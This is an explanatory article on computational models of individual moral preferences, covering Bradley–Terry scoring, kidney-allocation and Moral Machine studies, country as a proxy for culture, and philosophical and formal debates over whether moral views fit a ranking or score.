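# Computational models of individual moral preferences across cultures

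## What it means to model one person's moral preferences

A computational model of a person's moral preferences, or preference model for short, is a formula or program that takes a moral choice as input and predicts which option that person will choose or judge right. The choice might be which of two patients should get the only available kidney, or whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Psychologists fit such models to find out which considerations influence people's choices, and how strongly. Computer scientists want machines that have to make such choices to make them as the people concerned would. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists applications ranging from kidney allocation and food-bank deliveries to the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

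### Features, weights and scores

The modeller describes each option by its features, the properties the model can take into account, such as a patient's age or the number of lives saved. A person's weight for a feature is a number for how much one unit of it counts for or against an option. An additive model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to get the option's score, which many papers call its utility.

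Here is an example, with invented patients and invented weights. Two people consider the same two patients, who need the same kidney.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Person 1's weight | Person 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dependents | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Drinks a day | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

For Person 1, patient A scores 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, and patient B scores 6 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.4. For Person 2, patient A scores 0.5 and patient B scores 1.4.

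People do not answer like calculators, so most models turn the two scores into a probability. The usual way is the Bradley–Terry rule, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score A − score B)))

When the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Person 1's difference of 0.1 gives P(A) ≈ 0.52, which is close to even. Person 2's difference of −0.9 gives P(A) ≈ 0.29, so the model predicts that Person 2 will choose patient B about seven times in ten.

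Single weights are easy to misread. Person 1's weight on drinking is three times Person 2's, yet for both of them one daily drink cancels exactly two years of life gained (0.3 / 0.15 and 0.1 / 0.05). They differ over dependents, since one dependent is worth about 2.7 years to Person 1 and 12 years to Person 2. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently a person answers. Doubling all of Person 2's weights keeps every pair of patients in the same order but lowers P(A) from 0.29 to 0.14. Larger weights therefore mean that a person follows their own ranking more reliably. Anyone comparing weights between people or countries has to separate the ratios between weights from their overall size, because careless clicking can look like weak moral conviction.

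Some papers write the rule as a ratio. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give each patient a positive number p and set P(A) = p_A / (p_A + p_B). This is the same rule with p equal to *e* raised to the score, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) shows by taking logarithms. Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with made-up counts. Out of 100 people, 63 choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The best-fitting values are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 people making those choices. The values cannot match the counts exactly because only their ratios matter, which leaves two free numbers to fit three percentages.

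In research the calculation runs backwards like this. The answers come first, usually from pairwise comparisons, which are questions that show two options and ask which should be chosen. The researcher then looks for the weights that make those answers most probable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, write the equation for a single person *i*:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

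Here β_F is that person's weight on feature F, and A_F and B_F are the two patients' values for it. Only differences between the patients affect the prediction, so a feature with the same value for both drops out. To test the weights, researchers hold back some of the person's answers and compute held-out accuracy, the share of those answers that the model predicts correctly. For instance, in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted their model to each person's first eight answers and tested it on the remaining five.

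The same equation can also describe a group. Freedman and colleagues pooled all their participants' answers, and the resulting scores predict what a randomly selected participant would choose. Those scores may not match any one participant's preferences, so a good fit to pooled data is not evidence that the equation models any individual well.

### What the formula takes for granted

Adding up weighted features is a strong assumption, because it means that a second dependent counts as much as the first and that a dependent counts the same whether the patient gains two years or twenty. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, treat the additive model as a special case of a broader class of models, in which a person first simplifies or ignores some features and then combines what is left using a rule such as Bradley–Terry.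 For example, some people care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. If Person 1 were like that, patient B's two dependents would count as one, B's score would drop to 1.0, and P(A) would rise from 0.52 to 0.62 with the weights unchanged.

Flanigan and Si question two further assumptions. One is that people can always decide. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will spare either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers. In another, it will spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A respondent may be torn over the first choice and is indifferent to the second, but if forced to pick an option, they may answer either question arbitrarily. The standard Bradley–Terry rule doesn't allow ties, so it can't distinguish these two kinds, although statisticians have published versions with ties since 1967.

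The other assumption is that answers about single cases reveal how a person wants a rule to work overall. Someone may want a car's software not to put a disproportionate share of the harm on one group. For that person, whom to spare in one crash depends on whom the software spares in all the others, which a question about a single crash leaves out. One response is to have people compare whole policies. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), participants choose between policies for allocating hearts, each summarised by six figures, including the years of life gained per transplant and the transplant rate for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients. Such a choice can reflect a concern about the overall pattern, at least if one of the six figures measures it.

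### Trolleys, crashes and kidneys

These tasks descend from the trolley problem, which goes back to Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the chosen track will die. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name in 1976. Philosophers have been puzzled by how judgments differ between this case and similar ones. Most people would divert the trolley to save five, but most refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop it, though the number of deaths is the same. A preference model whose only feature is the number of deaths must treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, it needs a feature for how the death comes about, which someone has to think of beforehand.

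The largest data set comes from the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions there. Each scenario shows two outcomes, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the one they find preferable. The 20 kinds of character include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, male and female doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 scenarios, two each for species (humans against pets), number of lives, age, sex, fitness and social status, and one that is random. The site also varies whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car stays on course.

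To build a preference model from these pictures, Kim and colleagues counted the characters and translated them into more general features. A female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor", and three elderly pedestrians add three to "old". Kim and colleagues call a person's weights on these features "moral principles", though the weights might equally reflect sympathy or habit. There is also little data on each person. The design allows more than 25 million distinct scenarios, even without the random ones, and someone who plays a single session answers 13. To compensate, they use a hierarchical model, which estimates a person's weights together with those of the group.

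Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that trolley-type questions make people appear to want some lives treated as worth more than others, and report that a revised format gives different results. If they are right, some of the weights in a model built on such questions reflect the question format as much as the person's preferences.

For the simpler kidney task, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Respondents most often named age, health-related behaviour and general health as acceptable, though the instructions had given age as an example. The researchers gave each characteristic two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This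 gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and 289 participants each judged every pair. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reuses these pairs to compare language models with people.

Later versions use too many features to show participants every pair. Keswani and colleagues use eight, including years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the hours a week the patient could work after the transplant. They give participants 60 comparisons in a session, most of them random, and repeat a few several times to check whether the person gives the same answer each time.

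Results from one task may not carry over to another. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that a trolley case is a choice between acting and doing nothing, while a kidney case is a choice between two acts, and that brain studies have found different processes behind the two kinds of judgement. The questions are also worded differently. Visitors to the Moral Machine pick the outcome they prefer, whereas Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, which they stress is different from asking whom the participant would give it to. For instance, a person could well favour a parent of small children while believing that parenthood should not count.

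### Three separate questions

Studies often address three questions together: whether a formula for a person's morality exists, whether a researcher can learn it from the person's answers, and whether the same form of model works for people in another culture. Answering yes to one settles little about the others.

Whether the formula exists is the hardest to test, because fitting software will return weights for almost any set of answers, including random clicks. Accurate predictions of held-out answers are better evidence, but only for the kind of case tested, and a formula can predict a person's answers without resembling the way the person reached them. Even if the formula exists, it may be impossible to learn. Flanigan and Si prove that some concerns about a rule as a whole cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases, however many a person answers.

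To bring in culture, suppose Person 1 and Person 2 live in different countries. The additive model can easily represent both, since they differ only in their weights. But suppose a third person, from somewhere else, thinks that strangers should not rank patients and that the kidney should be allocated by lottery. No choice of weights on years, dependents and drinks expresses that view. A survey that forces an answer will still produce three weights for this person that look like everyone else's.

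### What stands in for culture

Kim and colleagues say that the group in their model can be "a country, a culture, or a region", but in practice it is nearly always a country. Awad and colleagues identified each visitor's country from the location of their device and compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. This location shows where someone was when they clicked, but not where they grew up. Awad and colleagues report that the site was available in ten languages, which did not include Hindi or Swahili, so many people could take part only in a second language. Other work refers to "societies" but still groups people by country. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, for example, gives society-level scores for individualistic morality that range from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

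Researchers in cross-cultural psychology compare nations mostly for practical reasons. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of the field, survey answers are easy to average by nation, and figures on wealth and inequality are also reported by nation. The review adds that the resulting national scores do not represent individuals. Researchers who study language models use similar shortcuts. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and finds that they rarely model culture directly, using country, language or a values questionnaire as a proxy instead.

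These stand-ins hide differences within groups. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises test sets that treat a few people's labels as the norms of a whole group, because this removes differences of class, gender, generation and religion. One of its examples puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Minorities get the least attention. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a survey of 105 tests of cultural alignment, 97.1% of which focused on majorities.

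Country explained only a small part of the variation in self-reported morality among 50,396 people in 67 countries, according to *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2023). It accounted for 12.3% of the variation in how central morality is to a person's self-image and 4.4% in how wide a circle of beings the person thinks deserve moral concern. Two other self-report measures fell in between. The rest of the variation was between individuals in the same country, although that share includes measurement error, and Elbæk and colleagues suspect that their survey method inflated it. People were describing themselves rather than choosing between patients, so the percentages may not hold for the weights in a model of such choices. Still, it would be risky for a model to give every Swede the average Swedish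 weights.

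## Philosophical arguments on whether a moral judgement is a preference

Before researchers fit weights for an individual, they have to decide what the weights should describe. Suppose a woman's brother and a stranger need the same kidney, and the stranger would gain more years of life from it. A researcher could ask her four different questions.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Who do you hope gets the kidney? | My brother |
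| Whom would you give it to? | My brother |
| Who should get it? | The stranger |
| What rule should all hospitals follow? | Go by the waiting list, and give relatives no say |

Given enough pairs of patients, the Bradley–Terry rule will fit her answers to any of the first three questions, but not to the fourth, because that answer doesn't name a patient. The resulting weights don't show which of the three questions she was answering.

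### Personal and ethical preferences

In economics, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) draws a precise distinction between a person's subjective preferences and their ethical ones, which can conflict. A man may morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income and still prefer it, or even fight for it, because it benefits him. Harsanyi finds this regrettable but not contradictory. Both preferences are the man's own, since an ethical preference is still one individual's value judgement about the welfare of society.

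What makes a preference ethical is the standpoint from which the person forms it. In a later essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would probably make him a badly paid official. That is a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he would have to choose between the two systems as if he had the same chance of occupying every position in either. Someone who chooses like this, and who maximises expected utility, will rank societies by their average utility:

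W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Here U₁ is the utility of the person in the first position, judged by that person's tastes and not the chooser's, and the utilities for the other positions, up to Uₙ, are defined the same way. Suppose three people would have utilities of 9, 2 and 1 under one system and 5, 5 and 5 under another. The person at the top of the first system personally prefers it, because it gives them a utility of 9 instead of 5. Morally, the same person should rank the second system higher, because its average utility is 5 and the first system's is 4.

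Harsanyi also derives this result from axioms. He assumes that everyone's personal preferences, and one individual's moral preferences, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. He also assumes that this individual morally prefers A to B whenever somebody personally prefers A and nobody personally prefers B. These assumptions imply that the individual's moral ranking follows a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and a further axiom of equal treatment makes the weights equal.

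Harsanyi's account leaves little room for individual moral outlooks. If two people agree about the facts, including how one person's utility compares with another's, he expects them to reach the same moral ranking. Person 1 and Person 2 in the kidney example weigh dependents against years of life very differently. On his account, either they disagree about how much the people concerned stand to gain or lose, or at least one of them isn't judging impartially.

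One can reject that definition of morality and still distinguish moral judgements from preferences. The woman with the sick brother knows that her hope and her judgement differ, even if she has never thought about average utility. But Harsanyi also supposes that people take up the moral standpoint only in "possibly very rare" moments, when they force themselves to. If so, a researcher can't assume that a volunteer comparing 60 pairs of patients has taken it up.

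### Commitment, and rankings of rankings

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) objects to inferring preferences from choices at all. In the theory of revealed preference, choosing x over y is defined as preferring x, and utility is a number the theorist assigns so that preferred options get higher values. By these definitions, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility, as long as each chooses consistently. Sen doesn't call the theory empty, because people can choose inconsistently, and economists have since run experiments to see whether they do. But consistent choices don't show why a person made them. A choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one.

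Sen calls one of these considerations commitment and contrasts it with sympathy. If hearing about torture makes someone sick, their concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make them feel better. If they feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, their concern is commitment. The woman in the example would act from commitment if she gave the kidney to the stranger while still hoping that her brother would get it. An observer who inferred her wishes from her choice would wrongly conclude that she wanted the stranger to get it.

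A personal ranking and an ethical ranking don't determine what a person does when the two conflict. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, presents Sen's response as a ranking of rankings. Its example is a person who prefers lamb to vegetarian food but wishes they had the opposite preference, and so orders the vegetarian dish.

The same thing can happen to the weights in a preference model. Suppose that someone's first reactions give a weight of 0.4 to a patient's coming from their own town, but they would rather give it no weight, so they rank the set of weights with 0 above the set with 0.4. If they correct themselves about half the time, the fitted weight may be somewhere near 0.2, which matches neither their inclination nor their principle. More answers of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise. Sen accepts that evidence about commitment therefore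 has to include introspection and discussion as well as observed choices.

### Beliefs and attitudes

Even if a researcher asks only what is right, and people answer only that question, philosophers disagree about what kind of thing the answers are. This is a dispute in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and whether they can be true. It affects how to interpret a model's output, such as the prediction, with a probability of 0.71, that Person 2 will judge that patient B should get the kidney.

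On one view, that judgement is a belief and can be false, just as a belief about which of two cities is larger can be. A model might correctly predict everything a person would say about the sizes of cities, including the mistakes, and so be an unreliable source on their actual sizes. Likewise, 0.71 is the probability that Person 2 will believe B should get the kidney, not the probability that this belief is true. The weights describe what Person 2 treats as a reason, and if Person 2 wrongly treats social status as one, a more accurate model will reproduce the error more faithfully. Widespread agreement might be evidence that a belief is true, but only if there is reason to think people are reliable about such matters.

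Expressivists hold that "B should get the kidney" expresses an attitude, such as approval, and doesn't describe a fact. On this view, the model describes Person 2's attitude, and there is no moral fact for Person 2 to get wrong. Describing the attitude is still not a moral judgement, because a psychologist can report that Person 2 approves of giving B the kidney while personally disapproving of it. Harsanyi holds a restricted version of this view, in which ethical judgements express only "special unbiased impersonal attitudes". A model fitted to biased or careless answers would then describe attitudes other than the ones ethical judgements express.

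Simple subjectivism, the view most favourable to the modeller, holds that "patient B should get the kidney" just means "I approve of patient B's getting the kidney". An accurate model of a person's preferences would then predict which of their moral statements are true. But two people who argue about who should get the kidney would each be reporting their own approval, and both could be right, which is hard to reconcile with their belief that they disagree.

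### From "people there prefer X" to "X is right there"

Cultural relativists hold that acts are right or wrong only relative to the standards of a culture. On this view, a model fitted to one country's answers computes what is right there only if three further assumptions hold. The answers must be about what is right rather than what the respondents would like. The respondents must belong to the culture and represent it, which a phone's location doesn't guarantee. And the culture's standards must be what its members say, on average, when questioned individually. They might instead be what its courts enforce, or what its members would accept after discussion. A better survey can help with the first two assumptions, but more answers can't settle the third, which is about what counts as a culture's standards.

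Averaging makes the third assumption less plausible. If half of a population gives a patient's dependents no weight and the other half gives them a weight of 0.8, the group norm in a hierarchical model is 0.4, a standard that nobody holds.

If all the assumptions are true, the model establishes that X is right by the standards of culture C. This doesn't oblige outsiders to go along with X, and it doesn't determine whose standards apply when the two patients come from different cultures. It does imply that a reformer within C who rejects X is mistaken by C's standards, but reformers usually know this already. The survey also can't support relativism itself, because people in different countries may disagree about a question that has one correct answer.

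Those who reject relativism need another way to infer what is right from what people prefer, and Sen and Williams give reasons to doubt that a general one exists. People under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, and inexperience or social conditioning can also keep people from desiring it. An accurate model of their preferences would give freedom little weight, but that would be a poor justification for the regime.

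Sen and Williams also deny that a stronger preference must count for more. In another of their examples, Mr A would like not to read a certain book, and feels even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They argue that A may have a right to decide what he reads, but has no right to decide what B reads.

Preferences still matter to what is right in many cases. If people in a village want a particular kind of funeral, that is a good reason to give them one, because people's wishes about their own funerals ought to count. That principle does not come from a poll of the village. It is not obvious that a wish about which stranger should die ought to count in the same way.

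### Reasons, values and roles

A more radical objection is that preferences are the wrong basic data. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) direct it at researchers who try to align AI systems with human values, and who usually represent those values by preferences and the preferences by a utility function. Mathematically, a preference is an ordering of two options. It can represent a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement, but it does not record why the person ranks the options that way. People construct their preferences out of reasons and values, such as honesty or health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model without the reasons is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new cases in ways the person would endorse.

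In the kidney example, two respondents might both give a dependent a weight of 0.4, one because they care about the children and the other because they think parents deserve some credit. Their models are identical, but the respondents will disagree about a devoted mother whose children will be well looked after whatever happens to her. A model that only counts dependents can't predict that disagreement.

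The obvious remedy is to add features, one for the children's welfare and one for desert. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in treating values as features that are combined into a score, but they see two problems. The first is that many values are complicated to apply. Judging whether an act is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do, and judging whether it is universalizable requires imagining everyone doing it. This seems more like a reason to improve the features than to stop using them.

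The other problem is harder to fix. Using a single score means assuming that people can always trade one value against another. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they are at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country where they would have material security but no political freedom. They may think that neither option is better, but also that the two are not equally good. Giving both options the same score misrepresents this view, because any small improvement to one option would then have to make it the preferred one.

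Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. First, a separate procedure for each value assesses the options. The second stage combines these assessments according to the context, and leaves options unranked if the values can't be combined. The third stage picks an action based on whatever ranking there is. For the kidney, one procedure might compare the years gained and another the time spent waiting. If these favour different patients and the person can't weigh them against each other, the patients stay unranked and the person might draw lots.

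Such a model would represent more moral outlooks than an additive one but would be harder to fit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about the values behind them, and suggest supplementing them with what language models have learned about evaluative words. They describe their paper as a research agenda and don't claim that any of its arguments is decisive. They also accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know roughly how much quality they would give up for a lower price. This exception is limited to settings without sharp moral dilemmas, but experiments on moral choice consist largely of such dilemmas.

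A modeller could try to model informed preferences instead of actual ones. Harsanyi suggested in 1955 that his postulates could refer to what people would prefer with perfect information, logic and care, which corrects for simple ignorance. But preferences also change when people adopt new ways of life or adapt to oppressive circumstances, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. Choosing which set to model requires a view about which changes of value are legitimate, and that view can't be derived from the preferences themselves.

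They suggest that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. When people rate a chatbot's answers for harmlessness, they are mostly judging how well each answer meets a standard, rather than how much they would enjoy it. Their ratings are evidence about that standard, which is the target for alignment. Users might well say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether it should.

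In kidney allocation, the target would be what a fair allocator should do, and a respondent's answers would be evidence about that. This suits public decisions, because few people think an allocation board should act on its members' personal fondness for certain patients. It is less useful to a psychologist who wants to know what one person thinks. People in different societies may also disagree about what a fair allocator should do, so researchers would still need to survey them.

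### What the people affected would agree to

Agreement might also explain how individuals make moral judgements. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, argues that many of these judgements approximate what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain. Contractualism is the family of ethical theories that base right and wrong on agreement.

Their central example shows that the division people would agree to can differ from the one with the largest total benefit. Two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, and Harsanyi's impartial chooser would favour that division if dollars measure utility. The first person would never agree to it. Under the standard bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, the parties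 choose the division with the largest product of gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x = 5, so each person takes five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. Levine and colleagues suspect that this is closer to most people's idea of a fair split. They cite experiments in which people dividing resources together did roughly what the Nash solution predicts and considered the result fair.

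The kidney is a stranger case because two patients can't share it. Whoever gets it, the other gains nothing and the product of their gains is zero, so the rule favours neither. If they can instead agree on a lottery that patient A wins with probability p, and the kidney is worth g_A to A and g_B to B, the product of their expected gains is p(1 − p) × g_A × g_B. This is largest at p = ½, however much more one of them would benefit. Bargaining therefore leads to a coin toss, a verdict that no weights on years, dependents and drinks could express. If the same two people had bargained years earlier, without knowing who would benefit more, each would have had better prospects under a rule that gives the kidney to whoever benefits most. A contractualist prediction therefore depends on which bargain people have in mind.

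People can't negotiate everything, so in the "resource-rational" part of the theory they take shortcuts to save effort. They imagine what the other person would accept, go by similar past agreements, or reuse general standards about people's welfare and about which kinds of act are allowed. If Levine and colleagues are right, a preference model often captures one of these shortcuts, so it should predict well while circumstances stay the same and do worse once people have a reason to renegotiate.

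Contractualism is compatible with scores. Nash's ranking orders outcomes by the product of the parties' gains, which is a score. The logarithm of that product is a sum, so an additive model gives exactly the same ranking if its features are the logarithms of each party's gain, all equally weighted. But this score represents what the people affected could accept rather than what the respondent wants.

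Levine and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their theory. It doesn't explain why people condemn acts without victims, such as eating certain foods, and a model for use across cultures needs to cover such judgements. It also has trouble with exploitation. A worker with no better option may accept very low pay and terrible conditions. Because both sides gain, the deal is acceptable on the most straightforward reading of the theory, but many people think something is wrong with it.

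### A score without a motive

Modellers can answer much of this criticism by treating a score as a summary of a person's choices, without claiming that it represents pleasure, self-interest or any other motive. Harsanyi's millionaire and Sen's committed altruist can each have such a score. A researcher who worries that preferences aren't moral judgements can ask for the judgements instead, as Boerstler and colleagues did when they asked who should get the kidney. The Bradley–Terry rule works just as well on judgements such as "A should get it" as on preferences such as "I prefer A".

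This answers the objection that utility models make everyone selfish. It also answers Sen's worry that it is circular to explain behaviour by preferences defined by that behaviour, as long as the model predicts held-out data accurately. The modeller does not have to take sides in metaethics, because people's answers can be predictable whether they state beliefs or express attitudes.

This reply leaves some problems unsolved. A model that omits motives cannot distinguish the two respondents who value dependents for different reasons until someone thinks of a case in which they would choose differently. Asking what "should" happen clarifies the question, but some people will still answer with what they would like. A hospital that allocates kidneys by the model also needs a reason to treat these people's judgements as authoritative, and the score cannot provide one if, as the modeller says,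 it only summarises choices and is not a moral claim.

The reply also works only if there is a ranking to summarise. A respondent might think that it is permissible to give the kidney to either patient, or that choosing between them on these grounds is wrong whichever patient receives it. Some moral theories also produce verdicts that fit no ranking.

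## Formal results on which moral views fit a ranking or a score

At its simplest, a moral view divides the options in each situation into permissible and impermissible ones, without ranking them. Philosophers write such a view as a rightness function, R, which takes the available options and returns the permissible ones. Suppose patients A, B and C need the same kidney. If R(A, B, C) = {A, B}, it is permissible to give the kidney to A or to B but wrong to give it to C. If R returns all three, any choice is permissible. If it returns none, every choice is wrong, a situation philosophers call a moral dilemma.

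A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. It reproduces a rightness function if the permissible options in every situation are exactly the highest-ranked ones available. This gives a simple test. If A is permissible when B and C are also available, A must rank at least as high as both, so it must remain permissible when only A and B are available.

A respondent might think that strangers shouldn't rank patients and that a lottery should decide. If the lottery is one of the options, a ranking can reproduce this view by putting the lottery at the top and every direct choice of a patient below it. If the only options are patient A and patient B, the respondent's rightness function returns neither. No ranking can reproduce that, because any ranking of A and B puts at least one of them at the top.

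### Sen's cake

Some moral views fit no ranking even though they always permit at least one option. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss Amartya Sen's 1993 example of a polite dinner guest who never takes the biggest piece of cake on offer.

| Pieces on offer | Permissible choices |
|---|---|
| Big, medium, small | Medium, small |
| Medium, small | Small |

When all three pieces are there, the medium and small ones are both permissible, so they must tie. When the big piece is gone, only the small one is permissible, so it must rank above the medium one. No single ranking can both tie the two pieces and place the small one higher.

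A looser kind of ordering doesn't help. Dietrich and List adapt a theorem by Marcel Richter that covers any set of verdicts on pairs, even circular ones. Such verdicts can reproduce a rightness function only if the function makes an option permissible whenever, for each of its current rivals, there is some situation in which that rival is available and the option is permissible. When the big piece is there, the medium and small pieces are both permissible. The medium piece would therefore have to be permissible when only those two are left, but it isn't.

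Pairwise comparisons would not reveal the problem. A guest who is offered only two pieces at a time always takes the smaller one, so a model with a positive weight on smallness predicts every choice. But when all three pieces are available, the same model wrongly predicts that the guest may not take the medium one. A model fitted to pairs of patients could fail in the same way when a hospital chooses from a longer list.

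### Redescribing the options

The obvious repair is to describe the options more fully, so that "taking the medium piece when it is the biggest" and "taking the medium piece when there is a bigger one" are different options. The guest ranks the second above the first. This is a good repair because the new descriptions include what politeness depends on here, which is whether the guest takes the biggest piece.

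But the method doesn't limit how much the description of an option can include. If each description includes the complete situation in which the option occurs, no option occurs in more than one situation, and a ranking can simply restate the verdicts by putting the permissible options in each situation above the impermissible ones. Dietrich and List show that this works for every rightness function, including one that favours patients according to the day of the week and the spelling of their names.

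A model that gains a new feature for every question has the same problem, because it fits all the answers used to build it but predicts nothing about the next one. Dietrich and List conclude that one has to decide beforehand which properties to allow, for instance because they are natural, simple or salient to people. That decision is partly moral and can't be derived from the mathematics.

### Can every moral theory become a ranking?

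Redescription is also the main tool in a long dispute about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total happiness, but a consequentialist can rank them in other ways. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for recasting a rival theory as consequentialist, which is to build whatever the theory treats as relevant into the outcomes. If it is wrong to break promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the recipe to the Ten Commandments by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks none of them above outcomes in which the agent breaks one. The verdicts stay the same, although God's will no longer explains them.

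Some moral views don't fit a single ranking that is the same for everyone. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a shared ranking Abe should break his. Most people think he shouldn't. Consequentialists usually respond by letting the ranking depend on who is acting. Abe then ranks breaking his own promise as worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs, even though a bystander does not.

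Other views seem to need two rankings. If you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache, taking the aspirin does the most good overall, but most people think you may also give it away. One theory permits an act unless some alternative is better both overall and for everyone except you, so it permits both choices. No single score can do the same. If taking the aspirin and giving it away had equal scores, a slightly worse headache for the stranger would break the tie and forbid you to take it. The theory with two rankings would still permit both.

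Dreier and Douglas Portmore think that devices like these can recast every plausible moral theory in terms of outcomes. The approach appeals to Portmore because it keeps the idea that outcomes decide what is right but avoids utilitarianism's harsher verdicts, such as permission to kill an innocent person for a slightly larger total of happiness.

Brown argues that not every moral theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism. If "the good" could mean anything, consequentialism would only claim that right acts are right. Brown therefore defines consequentialism as broadly as possible while keeping the idea that one ought to maximise something. Even this definition requires that the ranking of outcomes be the same for everyone, that there be no moral dilemmas, and that a more technical condition called dominance hold. Each condition rules out some familiar kinds of moral theory. In *Consequentialism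 and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard disputes part of this, arguing that a ranking shared by everyone is compatible with special duties not to do certain things oneself.

That part of the dispute matters little for a model of one person, because Abe's model can have Abe's own weights, including one for a feature such as "I break a promise". Dilemmas and cases like the cake are harder to model. Dreier and Portmore could say that the etiquette of cake is not a plausible moral theory, but Dietrich and List see no reason to dismiss it. The right choice under that etiquette also depends on which other options are available, so a ranking that varies only with the person choosing doesn't capture it.

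### Which properties matter, and how

Even a ranking that fits a moral view perfectly explains little. For example, "because A ranks higher" is a poor answer to why patient A should get the kidney. Dietrich and List therefore describe a moral theory in two parts. The first specifies which properties matter in each situation, and the second is a weighing relation that compares sets of those properties. An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties weighs at least as much as that of every available alternative.

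A property can depend on the alternatives as well as on the option itself. A dish is vegetarian whatever else is on the menu, but whether it has the most calories depends on the other dishes. In the cake example, the only relevant property is being polite to take, and the biggest piece on offer never has it. The medium and small pieces are therefore polite to take when there are three pieces, but only the small one is when there are two. The theory gives the right verdict in both cases without treating every dinner as unique.

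The same method can explain circular judgments. Suppose that curing one young person of a terminal illness produces 5,000 units of welfare, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment produces 10,000, and saving several billion from a very slight impairment produces 15,000. Many people would help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions. No scores for the three options can match these choices. Dietrich and List add a property, being disrespectful. An option is disrespectful if someone would lose far more by it than anyone would lose by an alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the alternative is curing the dying person. If every respectful option outweighs every disrespectful one, and welfare decides between options that are alike in this respect, all three choices follow and the weighing relation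 contains no circle. Circular answers may therefore mean that the model lacks a relevant feature, rather than that the respondent is confused.

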